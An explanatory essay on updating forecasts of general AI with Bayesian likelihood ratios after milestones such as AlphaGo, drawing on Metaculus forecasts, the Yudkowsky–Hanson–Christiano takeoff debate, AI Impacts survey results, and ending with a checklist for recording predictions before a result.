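After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, someone who expected general AI in about forty years had to decide whether to expect it sooner, and if so, how much sooner. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief given new evidence, requires estimating how likely the win was if general AI is coming fast and how likely it was if general AI is coming slowly. The first probability divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*. If the ratio is 1, the win should not change the forecast, however impressive it was.

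The rule is simplest with odds, which are the chance that a hypothesis is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that "fast progress" means general AI has an even chance of arriving within 15 years of 2016, and "slow progress" means an even chance within 60 years. Before the match, a forecaster gives fast progress a 30% chance. She gives a Go win by 2016 a 30% chance if progress is fast and a 15% chance if it is slow. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

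1. The odds before the match are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43.
2. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.15 = 2.
3. The odds after the win are 0.43 × 2 = 0.86.
4. The chance of fast progress is now 0.86 ÷ 1.86, or 46%.

She might instead think that the date of the win depended mostly on when a rich company took up the game. The two probabilities would then be closer, perhaps 0.25 and 0.20. The likelihood ratio would be 1.25, and the chance of fast progress would rise only to 35%.

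To turn these chances into dates, assume that under each hypothesis general AI is equally likely to arrive in every remaining year. If *w* is the chance of fast progress, the median wait *t* satisfies

*w* × 0.5^(*t*/15) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5^(*t*/60) = 0.5

| Situation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fast progress | Median wait for general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the match | | 30% | 38 years |
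| Win, probabilities 0.30 and 0.15 | 2 | 46% | 30 years |
| Win, probabilities 0.25 and 0.20 | 1.25 | 35% | 35 years |
| No win by 2016, probabilities 0.70 and 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 41 years |

The last row uses the first pair of probabilities, each subtracted from 1. Failure would have lowered the chance of fast progress by 4 points, while success raised it by 16. The changes are unequal because she thought a win by 2016 unlikely, at 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 19.5%, so she would have learned little from its absence. Weighted by how likely each result was, the two changes cancel out. A forecaster who moves the expected date of general AI earlier after each win, but never later after a year without one, will end up with a date that is too early, even if each revision looks reasonable.

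### Surprising wins and repeated wins

A result can be very surprising and still be weak evidence about general AI. Suppose a Go programmer in 2014 thought a win by 2016 had a 4% chance if general AI was coming fast and 3% if it was coming slowly. The win would surprise him greatly, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.33. An event with a 90% chance under fast progress and 30% under slow progress would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 3, even though it would surprise few people.

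The surprise still suggests that he misunderstood Go research, perhaps by overlooking what a large team could do. If he used the same reasoning to date general AI, he should be less confident in that date too and widen his range. But his mistake about Go doesn't by itself show whether his date for general AI is too early or too late, so it isn't enough reason to move the range earlier.

When one win follows another, the likelihood ratio for the second should use its probability given the first. In 2017 AlphaZero applied one learning method to Go, chess and shogi. Once a method has mastered Go, it will probably master chess whether general AI is near or far. If the chance is 80% under fast progress and 70% under slow progress, the ratio is 1.14, and the success at chess raises the estimate from 46% to only about 49%. Treating that success as a separate event, with another likelihood ratio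 of 2, would raise the estimate to 63%.

If the same method had failed at chess, the ratio would have been 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67, and the estimate would have fallen to 36%. So after a first win, a failure by the same method is more informative than another success. Libratus's win at poker was closer to independent evidence because it came from a different team with a different method, although faster computers helped both. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 should count almost as one result because they came from the same model.

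### The Metaculus forecasts for Go

A few people recorded probabilities for Go before the result. *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) was posted on Metaculus on 22 December 2015. The question attracted 131 forecasters, ended at 90% and resolved as "yes" on 15 March 2016, the day AlphaGo finished its match against Lee Sedol.

DeepMind announced the victory over Fan Hui about five weeks after the question opened. A participant in a later debate put the earlier forecast at about 20% and treated the rise to 90% as a reaction to the announcement. The final figure alone can't confirm either claim. If the participant is right, the odds rose from 0.25 to 9, which implies a likelihood ratio of 36. That large ratio applies to the question about Go, and the same announcement could have had a ratio close to 1 for general AI.

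It also contained the news that AlphaGo had beaten a professional in October 2015, too early to count for a question about 2016, and that AlphaGo would play Lee Sedol in March. The planned match mattered a great deal, because DeepMind could have had a program that strong all year without testing it against a professional in public. Some of the rise would therefore have come from learning about a company's plans.

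Forecasters who gave a 20% chance of a win at Go within one year may still have expected it fairly soon. Someone who gave every year the same 20% chance would have had a median wait of about 3.1 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8), whereas a median of ten years implies only about 7% for each year. If the Metaculus forecasters did begin at 20%, they already expected the win much sooner than Coulom had in 2014.

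### The claim about superforecasters

In a stronger version of this story, superforecasters went from about 20% to 90%. This version goes back to a 2021 discussion in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. He said he had agreed with them at the time.

Others pointed out that forecasts on Good Judgment Open and Metaculus were around 65% and had hardly changed since early February. On Metaculus, over 80% of forecasters had given AlphaGo more than a 20% chance. Yudkowsky replied that these sites were open to anyone and that he remembered superforecasters in particular being near 20%. He cited a comment by one forecaster but acknowledged that he might be wrong to remember reading it.

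The 90% came from someone else in the discussion, who suggested that the important change was on the Metaculus question about 2016. The claim therefore combines a recollection of what superforecasters thought about one match with a different crowd's final forecast on an easier question. Without a record of the superforecasters' own probabilities, it doesn't show that they misjudged AlphaGo.

The two questions differed in difficulty more than they might seem to. If AlphaGo had a 58% chance of winning each game, and the games were independent, it would have about a 65% chance of winning a five-game match and an almost 99% chance of winning at least one game. If a single win over a professional was enough to resolve the Metaculus question as yes, a person could consistently give 65% to AlphaGo winning the match and well over 90% to the Metaculus question.

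### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano on AlphaGo

Yudkowsky drew a larger conclusion from the Go programs. Since 2008 he had been arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to improve gradually as many firms built up and traded a large stock of specialised tools and knowledge. Yudkowsky thought one team with the right simple method might need very little of that stock.

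In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson. It had started without human games or anything else people had learned about Go over centuries, and within days of training it was stronger than any person. DeepMind had not needed to get its Go knowledge from other firms. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting that it would improve more slowly. He thought the outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his own view had been.

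Hanson replied that computer scientists had been finding simple, general tools with superhuman performance for decades, such as list-sorting programs and linear regression. A handful of such tools had never come close to producing general AI. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a valuable new one but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or nearly the last.

Hanson argued that a simple program could master Go even if general AI needs hundreds of further tools, so the win was about as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's, a likelihood ratio close to 1. Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's view, which stressed accumulated human knowledge, should have made such a program much less likely. Neither man had published beforehand how probable his view made a program like AlphaGo Zero, so each could decide afterwards that the win fitted his view well.

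In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he expected fairly steady progress towards general AI, because many well-funded teams compete and each small improvement is worth money. He thought that sudden jumps were more likely in neglected fields, and that Go had been one until large companies took an interest. By this reasoning, AlphaGo is weak evidence about general AI, which companies have not neglected.

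The recorded forecast for the Lee Sedol match gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, which fits Christiano's account better than a low forecast would have. By early 2016 it was public that Google and Facebook were working on Go, so if careful forecasters had still given AlphaGo only 20%, the companies' investment could not fully explain their surprise. However, the forecasters also knew by then that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. Bostrom's 2014 extrapolation, which put the win about a decade away, is some evidence of a real jump, but he made it before the companies' work was public.

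All three were mainly arguing about how suddenly general AI would arrive, but a forecaster who wants to revise a date needs hypotheses about when it will arrive. A sudden arrival could still be many decades away, so someone persuaded by Yudkowsky might keep the same median date and expect less warning.

### What AI researchers did with the news

The AI Impacts surveys show how a larger group's forecasts changed over eight years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results of the first three surveys. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures for that survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

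| Survey | Respondents | Median date for HLMI | Median date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between the first two surveys, programs beat professionals at two-player and six-player poker, and AlphaStar reached the top league in StarCraft II. The median forecast for HLMI moved by one year, while the median for full automation, which requires machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, moved 28 years later. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and by October 2023 the median for HLMI was 13 years earlier. In the invented example above, cutting the median wait from 38 years to 25 would require a likelihood ratio of about 3.

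The dates fit the idea that researchers gave game victories little weight and chatbots a lot, but they don't establish it. The flat period also included GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, which were not game programs and did not produce a lasting shift in the median either. In 2023, researchers may have been responding to what their colleagues and governments were saying as well as to what the models could do. Grace and Sandkühler's team mention two widely publicised letters about AI safety that year and the first moves towards regulation in several countries.

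The surveys can't isolate the effect of the Go victory, because Grace and colleagues began the 2016 survey two months after the Lee Sedol match. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that most of the group forecasts it reviewed fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those made since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. If AlphaGo had persuaded researchers that general AI was near, one would expect the dates to have moved earlier. Part of the change could come from wording, because an earlier survey asked about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person, which is a less demanding target than HLMI.

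### People who answered twice

Most of these comparisons involve different people, so a change in the median may reflect who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* reduced this problem in 2019 by recontacting all 352 respondents from 2016, and it matched 49 people's answers across the two surveys. The second survey came after Pluribus's win, and the group's median date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. With only 49 people, the change was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that there is no sign of a move towards earlier dates.

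The same project surveyed a new sample, which gave 2060. This is not strictly comparable with 2061 because the question had changed to when machines would do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) is better for comparisons over time because it kept almost all the 2016 questions unchanged.

The new respondents in 2019 did give earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones. Their date for AI writing a best-selling novel was almost 25 years earlier. Yet their dates for these milestones did not correlate significantly with their dates for human-level machine intelligence.

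The 2023 survey shows a similar gap. Forecast dates for 32 tasks had moved an average of one year earlier since the previous year, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for full automation. Researchers clearly don't work out a date for general AI by adding up milestones. They may have good reason not to, since the listed tasks could leave out whatever they think is hardest. Even so, a change in their forecasts for general AI is a poor measure of how much any particular milestone should count.

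### Limits of the survey figures

Even a one-year change is smaller than the effect of how individual forecasts are combined. When the 2019 team reanalysed the 2016 data and pooled the forecasts differently, the median moved from 2061 to 2058. Question wording has a bigger effect. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities forecast a median of 17 years until HLMI, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years forecast a median of 34.

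The form of the question probably did not cause the 13-year shift, because both surveys used both forms. Even the longer wait of 34 years was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022. The shift was also statistically significant among people who saw the fixed-probability form. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had opinions very similar to the others'.

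The December 2024 result needs more caution. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, compared with 15% in 2023 and 21% in 2016. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. If those staff expect general AI sooner than academics do, the median for the whole field would be earlier than 2042. The answers were also over a year and a half old when AI Impacts published the survey.

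The surveys measure how much researchers changed their forecasts, but not whether they were right to do so. Researchers could have moved their dates too little after AlphaGo or too much after ChatGPT.

### A checklist for the next milestone

Memory is a poor record of what people expected. Two people who were around MIRI in early 2016 later disagreed about whether AlphaGo's timing had surprised its staff. A forecaster can avoid such arguments by writing down four things before the next result. Diplomacy is a convenient example because Cicero played it well but not at a superhuman level. In about late 2025, 101 forecasters on a Metaculus question listed beside Adrian's gave a median date of July 2027 for superhuman play. The probabilities below are again invented.

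1. **Name the rival hypotheses.** Give each one a date and a starting probability. For example, fast progress might mean an even chance of general AI within 10 years, and slow progress an even chance within 40, with a 30% chance that fast progress is correct.
2. **Write the probabilities before the result.** Decide how likely the milestone is under each hypothesis by a fixed date, and which match or score will count. If a program has already won a similar game by the same method, take that win into account here.
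3. **Adjust for effort.** Separate the chance that a strong team tries from the chance that it succeeds. Suppose a team is equally likely to try to master Diplomacy by the end of 2028 under either hypothesis, and would succeed 90% of the time under fast progress and 70% under slow progress. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.70 = 1.29 and raises the 30% to 35.5%.
4. **Record what failure would mean.** If a strong team tries and fails, the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.30 = 0.33, and the 30% falls to 12.5%. If nobody makes a serious attempt, it stays at 30%.
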